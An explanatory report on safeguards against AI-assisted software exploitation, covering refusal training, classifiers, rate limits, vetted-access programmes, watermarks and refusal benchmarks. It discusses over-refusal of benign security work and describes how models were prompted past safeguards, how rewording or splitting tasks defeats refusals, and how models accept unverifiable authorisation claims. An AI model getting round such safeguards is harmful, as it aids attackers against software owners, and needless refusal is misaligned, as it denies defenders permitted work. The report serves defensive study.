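# Technical safeguards against AI-assisted exploitation: refusals, rate limits and code watermarks

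## How AI models help with exploitation and where safeguards can act

AI models can now find security flaws in software and write code that exploits them. The companies that build these models sell this ability to programmers and security teams, who use it to fix software. The companies try to keep it from attackers by training the models to refuse some requests, screening inputs and outputs with separate systems, limiting how much each account can use, and checking who their customers are. Researchers have also worked on watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the code a model writes that could later help an investigator identify where the code came from.

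A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes a good deal of work, and an AI model can help with nearly all of it.

### One bug, from discovery to patch

Suppose a small theatre sells tickets through a web program that many other theatres also use. The program checks that the seats exist but not that the number of tickets is above zero. An order for minus two tickets goes through, and the program credits the buyer with the price of two seats.

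Someone first has to notice the flaw. A person might read the order code line by line or type odd values into the form. A model can do the same across thousands of files and list suspicious places, some of which will be false alarms. The finder therefore confirms the flaw by setting up a private copy of the program, ordering minus two tickets and checking that the credit appears. A small piece of code that does only this is called a proof of concept, and it shows that the flaw is real without harming anyone. A model can write one, run it and, if it fails, use the error message to try again.

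Defenders depend on published proofs of concept. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how researchers at VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks on them, run these examples against their own targets and build detection rules from the results. By mid-August 2026 the team had reviewed more than 17,800 public examples and write-ups, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. AI accounts for part of that growth, but it also produces a fair amount of junk. Fake AI-written proofs of concept now commonly appear for well-known flaws, and the team's most common reason for rejecting an online repository is that it contains no exploit code.

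A thief must develop the proof of concept into an exploit that works on whichever version of the software each theatre runs and turns the credits into something worth having. Against well-protected software, the attacker often has to combine several flaws into a chain. This work is ordinary engineering with a lot of debugging, which models are good at. The attack itself begins when someone runs the exploit against a theatre that has not agreed to it. At this stage, an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task with little supervision, could carry out the steps as well as write the code for them.

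The patch is the change that removes the flaw, in this case a line that rejects any order for fewer than one ticket. A model can write that line, test it and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program. But a published patch can also reveal the flaw it repairs, and theatres that are slow to install it stay exposed. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of software to find these repaired flaws, more than to discover new ones. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security firm CrowdStrike observed that 88% of attacks involving a public proof of concept began within 48 hours of its publication.

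An n-day is a flaw that the software's maker has already patched and disclosed. A zero-day is a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI uses the term for any such flaw, while Greig reserves it for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

### How capable the models are

OpenAI grades the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the level above "High", in a forthcoming model, Astra. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra "Critical", the first time it had placed any model at that level. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

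A model reaches Critical if, with no help from people, it can discover zero-days of every severity in many of the hardened systems that society depends on, and write exploits that work against them. It also reaches Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end. Hardened software has extra layers of protection, so a single programming mistake is not enough to give an attacker control.

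The strongest evidence comes from two trials in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model. Experts gave Astra standard research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but contributed no ideas of their own. In the browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and chained them into an exploit that broke out of the browser's protective compartment. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI then had the model write vulnerability reports and patches, and sent the findings to the maintainers. Together, this work covered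 every step of the theatre story except the attack on a real victim.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, but OpenAI suspects that some of these flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two zero-days.

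An outside tester, the security lab Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results are slightly at odds with the definition, which refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's own trials show that the model can defeat some of them, given time and up to 64 helper agents working in parallel. It is less clear how many it can defeat, though OpenAI regards its tests as a lower bound. The question matters little for most software, such as a theatre's ticketing program, because it is far less well defended than a current browser.

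OpenAI's scores on the newer V8 set are also for Astra with the access that the company gives defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Ordinary customers get the same model with more safeguards.

### Recorded and exploited vulnerabilities

Software makers and security organisations publish most newly found flaws in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, where each flaw receives a CVE number. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* add up to about 109,300 entries for 2026 by December 5, compared with about 47,800 for all of 2025. There were 17,223 in November 2026, up from 3,009 in November 2025.

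AI explains much of this, probably most of it. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searching. But the count also depends on who files entries and how. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes, including organisations clearing their backlogs and open-source projects receiving sustained scrutiny for the first time. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 the Linux project began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes, which raised the totals without making Linux less secure.

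Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 flaws newly seen in attacks during the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same months. The ratio was still about 1.4% in mid-November, according to Cornelißen. In the second half of 2023, it was 2.7%. The ratio is rough because a flaw published years ago and first attacked in 2026 counts among the exploited flaws but not the published ones.

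| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vulnerabilities (Epoch AI) | about 47,800 in all of 2025 | about 109,300 by December 5 |
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of newly published ones (VulnCheck) | 2.7% in the second half of 2023 | 1.4% in the first half |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half |
| Exploited flaws counted by Google (Greig) | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 in eight months |

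A steady share of a fast-growing total still means more attacks. Cornelißen reports 1,363 exploited flaws for the year by mid-November. If that figure and VulnCheck's 495 measure the same thing, the monthly pace more than doubled after June. Other lists show slower growth. Cisco Talos researchers found that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited ones rose 37% (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them.

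Flaws found with AI do not seem to be unusually dangerous. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of them and confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. However, exploitation often comes to light months or years after a flaw is published, so attacks on the newest flaws may not have been detected yet. These figures also do not measure how much AI helps attackers, because lists of exploited flaws do not show whether a model wrote the exploit.

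The surge does show a great deal of defensive work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. It reported that one partner, Palo Alto Networks, then shipped a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. A safeguard that stopped models from looking for vulnerabilities would also prevent this defensive work.

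### The path of a request

A programmer at the company that makes the ticketing software might paste the order code into a chat window and ask the model to find any flaw and write a test that proves it. A thief with a copy of the code could send the same request. The request is dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders, and the text doesn't show which of them sent it. Blocking the programmer would be a false refusal, and letting the thief through would be a missed request. Stricter settings generally reduce missed requests but increase false refusals. To reduce both, a developer needs a better way to tell the two people apart, and each stage of handling a request provides different evidence for that. Where developers draw the line between allowed and blocked work is a separate question.

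Most people use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can check requests when they arrive and answers before they are sent back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training produced) and run the model on their own computer, where most of these checks don't apply.

Safeguards can act first at the level of the account, because the service may already have a programmer's name, employer and past requests before she types anything. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of risky help to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and gives defenders more access through Daybreak Blue. Volume limits also apply to the account. The service can count tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which are often shorter than a word. Searching a whole operating system uses far more tokens than asking about one function.

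Next, a classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller AI system, can label the incoming request as allowed or blocked, and the service can act on that label before the main model starts work. If the request passes, the model may still decline all or part of the task because of its training. For example, it might explain the missing check and write the patch but decline to write a script that drains the theatre's account.

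A classifier can also read the model's answer as the model produces it and cut it off partway. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which work from the model's internal signals instead of its finished text. With an agent, requests and answers alternate for hours as the model issues a command, reads the result and issues the next. Astra's work on the browser took 41 hours in all, and a check on the opening instruction alone would have missed nearly everything that followed.

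The service may keep a log of exchanges with the model. Reviewing the log can't stop an answer that has already been sent, but it can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single exchange. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions, accounts and products, to do something harmful. If a review finds misuse, the service can suspend the account before the next request.

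Once the code is on someone else's computer, the thief can run, edit or sell it, and the developer can neither see nor prevent this. A watermark is meant for this last stage. If the model embedded a pattern in the code while generating it, an investigator who recovers the code from a damaged system might link it to the model, or even to an account.

Refusals, classifiers and rate limits try to prevent harm, so they should be judged by how much harmful help they stop and how much legitimate work they block. A watermark doesn't directly prevent harm, since a marked exploit runs just as well as an unmarked one. Its value depends on whether someone finds the code and can still read the mark. It also covers only code the model wrote. If an attacker asks the model only where the flaw is and then writes the script by hand, the script will have no watermark.

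## Which security requests developers allow and which they block

Developers have to decide which requests to stop before they can train a model to refuse them or build a classifier to block them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. In early July, Anthropic published its rules for Fable 5, which divide security work into four categories and give examples of each.

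| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; self-spreading malware; tampering with logs to hide an intrusion | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
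| Benign use | Debugging; fixing known flaws; analysing logs after an attack | Allow |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to see how far an intruder could get. Anthropic calls the precaution in the low-risk row the safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

The categories run from work that mostly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware, to work that mostly helps defenders, such as writing patches. But Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading detection software or copying data out of a network. It prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

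Exploit development is not in the prohibited category because security professionals do it routinely. Companies pay for penetration tests to learn which of their flaws an intruder could really use, and a working exploit demonstrates this. A thief could use the same exploit, but Anthropic distinguishes the two cases by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, vetted users can therefore apply to have the high-risk blocks lifted, but not the prohibited ones.

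### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Defenders nearly always need to find flaws, but only some of them need to exploit any. For example, someone has to notice the missing check before the programmer at the ticketing company can add it, but she doesn't need to write a script that drains an account. Anthropic also cites a long-held view in the security community, shared by the US government, that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

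Attackers can sometimes use other people's findings, such as a public report or a patch, to build an exploit. Anthropic responds by blocking that later step, the automatic generation of exploits.

Allowing requests to find flaws while blocking requests to exploit them only works if a model can be good at the first task without also providing the second. Anthropic's tests suggest that models with similar ability to find flaws can differ in their ability to exploit them. One test gives a model an open-source program and a place to feed it input, but no hints about where a flaw might be. The model earns a low score for making the program crash and the top score for taking control of what it executes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, reports that Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but that Opus 5 reached the top score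 on only 4 targets, against 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1 reports top scores on 17 targets and scores above zero on 78.7%.

So the three models found flaws about equally often but differed a good deal in what they could do with them. The result may not extend to the most obscure flaws, because every target in the test already had a known input that crashed it. The strongest models still seem to have an edge in finding those flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that an unnamed security firm compared Mythos 5.2 with every other frontier model it had tested, and that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by all the others.

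### What other models can already find

Anthropic's July rules treat these obscure flaws separately. Anthropic uses the term "high-uplift" vulnerability finding for flaws that no other widely available model could find, and puts it in the high-risk category alongside exploit development, because Fable 5 would be giving an attacker something new. When other widely available models could find the flaw, blocking the request mostly hurts defenders, since an attacker can use one of those models instead.

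Anthropic had just applied this reasoning to a real case. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified them, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

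Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so by its own test the behaviour was hardly worth blocking. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company evidently weighed other things as well, since it was under government pressure and its two newest models were suspended. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

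Under this test, a request can also move from high-risk to low-risk without any change in Fable 5. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it that month, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the model would have given an attacker a serious advantage. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a model that finds it today would give an attacker no further advantage.

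It is hard to see how a classifier could apply this test when a request arrives. Nobody yet knows what flaw the model will find, let alone whether Kimi would have found it too, so the classifier has to predict from the request alone. In the Amazon case, Anthropic could answer the question only afterwards, once it had the flaws.

The test also makes each company's rules depend on its competitors' releases. Once any developer offers a strong bug-finding model with light safeguards, the flaws that model can find no longer count as high-uplift for other developers. This is reasonable for each company individually, since its own block would no longer stop anyone. But the industry could loosen its rules step by step without anyone having judged the end result safe.

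Which requests a developer blocks also depends on how capable the model is. Claude Sonnet 5 is much weaker at security work than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gives it lighter safeguards, like those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. When Fable blocks a security request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead.

### How the rules changed between versions

Anthropic loosened its rules on finding vulnerabilities within three months. According to The Hacker News (2026), it designed the classifier for Fable 5's June launch to block offensive work in general, including reconnaissance and vulnerability discovery. The July categories allowed some discovery. On July 24, Anthropic released Opus 5 and let all of the model's users search source code for vulnerabilities. On September 1, it extended this permission to Fable 5.1, its most capable general-access model.

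Both models still block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable versions of programs that customers usually receive. Anthropic reasons that professionals and hobbyists both look for bugs in source code, the text that programmers write, as a core part of writing secure software, whereas people who search binaries are more often attackers without access to the source. It accepts that this blocks some innocent work.

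Read literally, the new permission also covers the hard-to-find flaws that the July list called high-risk. For source code, the decision therefore now depends mainly on the form of the material rather than on a comparison with other models. This rule is much easier to apply because a classifier can quickly distinguish source code from a binary.

Whether a requester has the source code or only the binary is a less reliable guide to who is asking. Anyone, including an attacker, can download the source code of Firefox or the Linux kernel. A theatre that bought its ticketing software may have only the binary and still have good reason to want the flaws found. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October, describes the permitted work as finding vulnerabilities in "your own source code", but the code itself doesn't show whether the requester owns it.

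Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation for general users. In early testing, it blocked about 60% fewer security requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. A more accurate classifier could explain the drop as easily as a more permissive rule could.

The published categories don't always match what users experience. The July list classifies reverse engineering of malware (taking a malicious program apart to see how it works) as benign. By October, Anthropic was warning ordinary users that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and suggesting that affected professionals apply for vetted access.

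### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI sorts security work by the access a customer needs. Its published list covers GPT-5.5, an older model than Astra. Everyone can use GPT-5.5 for code review, patching and threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system). Verified defenders get "more precise safeguards" for confirming that reported flaws are real, analysing malware and checking that patches work. Penetration testing and exploit development require a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with stronger checks on the customer.

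The resulting order is close to Anthropic's, and both companies keep exploit development away from ordinary accounts. But OpenAI's definition of abuse puts more weight on permission. Dual-use work becomes abuse when someone does it with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what they are authorised to do. Under this definition, nobody can classify an exploit without knowing whose system it is for.

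According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the earlier model GPT-5.3-Codex, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used classifiers to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. This split seems sensible because a model needs little context to recognise a request to steal passwords, and in doubtful cases a weaker answer hurts an honest user less than a refusal.

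### Five requests about one bug

In the ticketing program, an order for minus two tickets gives the buyer a credit. The table sorts five requests about this flaw. Neither company has ruled on such a case, so the placements are an interpretation of their published lists.

| Request | Anthropic (Fable 5.1) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why the order produces a credit | Allowed | Allowed by default |
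| Find the flaw | Allowed in source code, blocked in a binary | Allowed by default as code review |
| Write the patch | Allowed | Allowed by default |
| Prove on a private copy that the flaw is exploitable | Likely to be blocked without vetted access | Needs trusted access, possibly GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Write a script that collects credits from every theatre using the program | Blocked | Forbidden at every level without the theatres' permission |

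Requests to prove that the flaw is exploitable are harder to classify. A careful programmer who writes the patch also writes a test that orders minus two tickets and checks that the program rejects the order. If she runs that test on the unpatched program, the order goes through, which gives her a proof of concept. The rules allow the test as secure coding but may block the proof of concept as exploit validation, though both can be the same few lines. The distinction is clearer for a browser flaw, because an exploit that takes over the browser requires much more than a test that crashes it.

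The last request also has a legitimate version. A theatre could hire a tester to collect credits from its own system and see whether anyone notices. The script would be nearly identical, but the theatre's permission would make it acceptable, and the model can't detect that permission.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the automated checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A full code repository with years of history and a company's internal notes suggests that the user works at that company. An agent can also tell whether it is attacking a copy on the same machine or a website somewhere else. But the repository could be stolen, and the model can't verify a letter of authorisation pasted into a chat. A model that gives weight to such evidence will help convincing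 liars as well as honest users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

Better evidence has to come from outside the conversation. The October 6 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires confirmation, before an in-house team gets access for offensive work, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also asks for evidence such as professional certifications, preferably from sources Anthropic can check itself. These checks establish that a team is real and has promised to get permission, but they don't give the model a list of the systems that the current permission covers. If an approved tester strays from their employer's systems to another organization's, the commands look the same apart from the address.

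## Training models to refuse exploit requests

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents, including plenty of security research and exploit code. Refusal training later adjusts the model's parameters so that the model itself declines certain requests, without a separate classifier. *FORTRESS* (2025), which introduces a test of national-security risks, reports that most developers use refusal training, with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and deliberative alignment.

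### From a written policy to a trained model

Developers usually begin with a detailed written policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published categories are too coarse for training, because the model must handle thousands of requests that fall near a boundary. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each request on five properties and ignoring the user's stated purpose. The table applies this scheme to a request to copy files that seem to contain passwords or keys out of cloud storage and then delete the activity logs.

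| Property | Question | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the model carry out? | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could the attack do? | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise does the answer show? | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve security? | Limited |
| Expected frequency | How often do legitimate users ask for this? | Low |

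An answer's value to an attacker is roughly the increase in the attack's chance of success multiplied by the harm the attack would do. Technical complexity matters because help with a difficult step raises that chance more than information anyone can find with a search engine. An answer's value to defenders is roughly its benefit to one legitimate user multiplied by the number of such users who need it. Linder and colleagues estimate harm from a single answer because a small share of attacks causes most of the damage, whereas the benefits accumulate across many ordinary users.

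The ratings are expert judgements, and each developer still has to decide how much risk to accept. But the ratings distinguish between requests that a ban on a topic would treat the same. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing exploits for those vulnerabilities is the main technical work of an attack, and finding targets and running the exploits against them nearly completes it.

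The developer then turns the policy into example requests with preferred answers. People write some of these and other models generate the rest. If a programmer asks for a patch that rejects orders for minus two tickets, the preferred answer is the patch. If someone asks for a script that collects credits from every theatre using the program, the preferred answer is a refusal, perhaps with an offer to help fix the bug. Training on these examples makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Pairs of requests that look alike but need different answers are especially useful, because without them the model might learn to refuse anything that mentions an exploit.

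Agents need a different kind of training example, because they can do harm through their actions even if every message they write is harmless. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated environments, modelled on real cybersecurity sessions, in which the model has to act safely as well as answer safely. For example, an agent might be testing a private copy of the ticketing program when it finds a password for the live system. It should leave the password alone, even though there is no new request for it to refuse.

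Examples can't cover every case, so developers also use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer and then acts as the grader. Deliberative alignment also teaches the model the policy itself and trains it to work out which rule applies before it answers.

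The grader has to penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers, because otherwise the model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything. The balance between the two penalties largely determines how cautious the model becomes. Astra refuses more strictly for higher-risk accounts because OpenAI set a second boundary during training.

Developers also use attacker models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, to write prompts designed to get prohibited help from the model being trained. When a prompt works, the developer can add it to the training cases, reward the model for refusing it and have the attacker search for another. This approach tries far more prompts than human testers could, but the model may learn to resist only the kinds of prompts that one attacker writes. OpenAI therefore uses some attackers only for testing.

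### Safe completion

Older refusal training mostly taught models to judge a request and then either help in full or decline. This works for ransomware requests but not for dual-use requests, where the model has to guess what the user intends.

OpenAI now trains its models to give what it calls safe completions. The grader judges the model's answer, which should help as much as possible without including anything the policy prohibits. If someone asks for an explanation of the ticketing bug and a script that exploits it at other theatres, a safe completion would explain the missing check and supply a patch, but leave out the script. The model still refuses outright if no useful part of the request is harmless.

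Safe completion makes the user's cover story less important, at least in principle. Under yes-or-no training, someone who convinces the model of their good intentions gets everything they asked for. Safe completion leaves the script out whatever the user says, so an honest tester who needs it doesn't get it either.

Refusing to write an exploit while still explaining the flaw gives more protection when the exploit is harder to write. Anyone who understands the ticketing bug can write the script in minutes, so the supposedly harmless explanation gives a thief nearly everything needed. Exploiting a flaw in a modern browser takes an expert days or weeks even with an explanation, so withholding the exploit is a much bigger obstacle.

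OpenAI's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stay within the policy. A refusal counts as safe, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

That improvement doesn't hold for every subject. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra's safety score on the most severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, but its score for not refusing benign requests fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. The drop is small, but it shows that making a model safer still sometimes makes it refuse more benign requests.

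### How researchers measure refusal

Measuring refusal requires a set of prompts and a rule for deciding which answers count as refusals. RMCBench, published in 2024, was an early prompt set for malicious code. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that it contained 473 prompts covering eleven categories of malware. In the original tests, eleven models refused 28.71% of the prompts on average, but only 11.52% when the task was to complete or translate existing code. Those models are long out of date, but the gap shows how much the form of a request can matter.

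Many other collections followed. In May 2026, Young and Moody reviewed thirteen of them in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* and concluded that refusal rates measured on different collections are not comparable. The smallest has 100 prompts and the largest 12,662. Some consist of single requests, while others use long conversations or agents working through a task. They also categorize malware differently. Firmware, hardware and supply-chain attacks get little attention across the collections.

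The thirteen collections also differ in how they label answers. Some use people, some use another model, and some don't report their method. None reports a standard measure of how well several judges agreed on whether an answer was a refusal. Agreement matters because many answers are partial. If a model explains a flaw, writes half of an exploit and adds a warning, one judge may call that a refusal and another may call it help. Young and Moody did not average the published rates because the average would have had no clear meaning.

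*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI grades partial answers. Graders first rate how harmful the request is, before they see the response, because a harmless response can make the request look innocent. They then rate how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. A user who received an explanation would still need to program the tool and choose a victim, while one who received working code would only need to choose a victim. Together, the ratings determine how serious the failure is. A working attack tool is a medium-level failure if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim.

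### Working code and security knowledge

Many collections mix requests for working malicious code, such as "Write a keylogger" (a program that secretly records what someone types), with requests for information about attacks, such as "explain how a keylogger works". Someone who gets the code can run it immediately, while an explanation still leaves them to build the program. Many people who ask for explanations are students or defenders.

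A single refusal rate doesn't distinguish requests for exploit code from requests for knowledge. Suppose a collection has 50 of each. One model refuses 45 requests for code and 5 for knowledge, and another refuses 5 for code and 45 for knowledge. Both refuse 50% of the requests, but the second would be much more useful to a criminal and much less useful to a student.

The mix of prompts can also change a single model's score. A model that refuses 90% of knowledge requests and 40% of code requests would score 80% on a collection in which four-fifths of the prompts ask for knowledge and the rest ask for code, but 50% if those proportions were reversed.

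In an unpublished test of thirteen coding models, Young and Moody found that the models refused nearly all the requests for knowledge but far fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Models should refuse the code requests more often, since code is closer to causing harm. One plausible explanation is that general safety training teaches models to refuse harmful topics discussed in ordinary language, and this carries over poorly to programming tasks.

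Young and Moody gathered 3,133 prompts from four earlier collections, including RMCBench, so that researchers could test requests for code separately from requests for knowledge. Five models from different companies labelled each prompt, and Young and Moody used the majority label. Further filtering left 1,554 code prompts, with 388 knowledge prompts for comparison.

The labels seem reasonably reliable, though probably less so than the paper reports. The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It reports a kappa of 0.876 and unanimous agreement among the five judges on 69.3% of prompts. These figures are inconsistent if every judge labelled every prompt. Even if all the remaining prompts split four to one, two randomly chosen judges would agree about 88% of the time. With two possible labels,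 they would agree at least 50% of the time by chance, so kappa could be at most (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.75. A kappa of 0.75 would still be good agreement, and the distinction between code and knowledge remains useful.

### Current results

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, with the production classifiers switched off so the test measures only the model's own refusals. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training.

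| Model | Adversarial cybersecurity prompts refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

Astra is clearly harder to manipulate than its predecessors, though the table probably exaggerates the difference. The attackers were told to break earlier GPT models, so they produced prompts those models were likely to fail. OpenAI cautions that the older scores don't represent ordinary traffic. Astra's result is better evidence of what its training achieved, especially because half the prompts came from an unfamiliar attacker, but about one prompt in twelve still succeeded. An attacker can also try more than once, which OpenAI tests separately.

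Luna refused more of these prompts than the more capable GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A refusal rate therefore needs to be reported alongside how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

Cybersecurity was also Astra's weakest category. It refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of similar prompts about biology and violence. The older models, by contrast, had their highest refusal rates in cybersecurity. Firm refusals may be harder to train in a field where many similar requests deserve help, though differences between the prompt sets could also explain the result.

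In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. They counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. These rates are not comparable with Astra's 8.5% failure rate because the prompts and scoring rules were different.

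Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1 that tests each model on harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same type of harm. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the first measure and none on the second.

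The Index draws on five tests, including CyberSecEval-AA for cybersecurity and FORTRESS-AA. It deliberately starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out areas where context matters a lot. This makes the scores easier to defend, but most disputed exploit requests depend on context, so a high score gives little indication of whether a model would help the programmer prove that her ticketing bug is real.

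The Index also tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what an attacker would face in each case, but a closed model's score can include the effect of other safeguards as well as its trained refusals.

How a benchmark counts prompts blocked by other safeguards can distort its scores. On its FORTRESS leaderboard, Scale Labs gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A service with an overactive filter would therefore look safer without appearing to refuse more harmless prompts.

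### Why trained refusals fail

A model learns to refuse by training on examples of text, and its decision can depend more on the wording of a request than on what the user wants done. Linder and colleagues found that three frontier models refused one version of the cloud-storage request and complied with another that asked for the same actions and differed only in its introduction.

The same weakness affects defenders, because their legitimate questions often contain alarming words. Scale Labs, which studied models that refused defenders, recommends that models reason about intent instead of reacting to vocabulary. Linder and colleagues recommend setting stated intent aside and judging the technical content. Despite this difference, neither group would trust claims that a user types into a prompt. Scale Labs would have the system around the model supply proof of authorisation.

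A large task can also look harmless when it is split into parts. Oathout and colleagues describe a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers backed by the Chinese state used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Linder and colleagues cite the campaign as an example of many small requests adding up to a serious attack. They accept that their own ratings would miss this, because each rating covers a single request. Oathout and colleagues therefore score the whole conversation, so three partial answers that together make a working tool are scored as that tool. But a model can't consider requests it has no access to, such as those the same person makes through another account.

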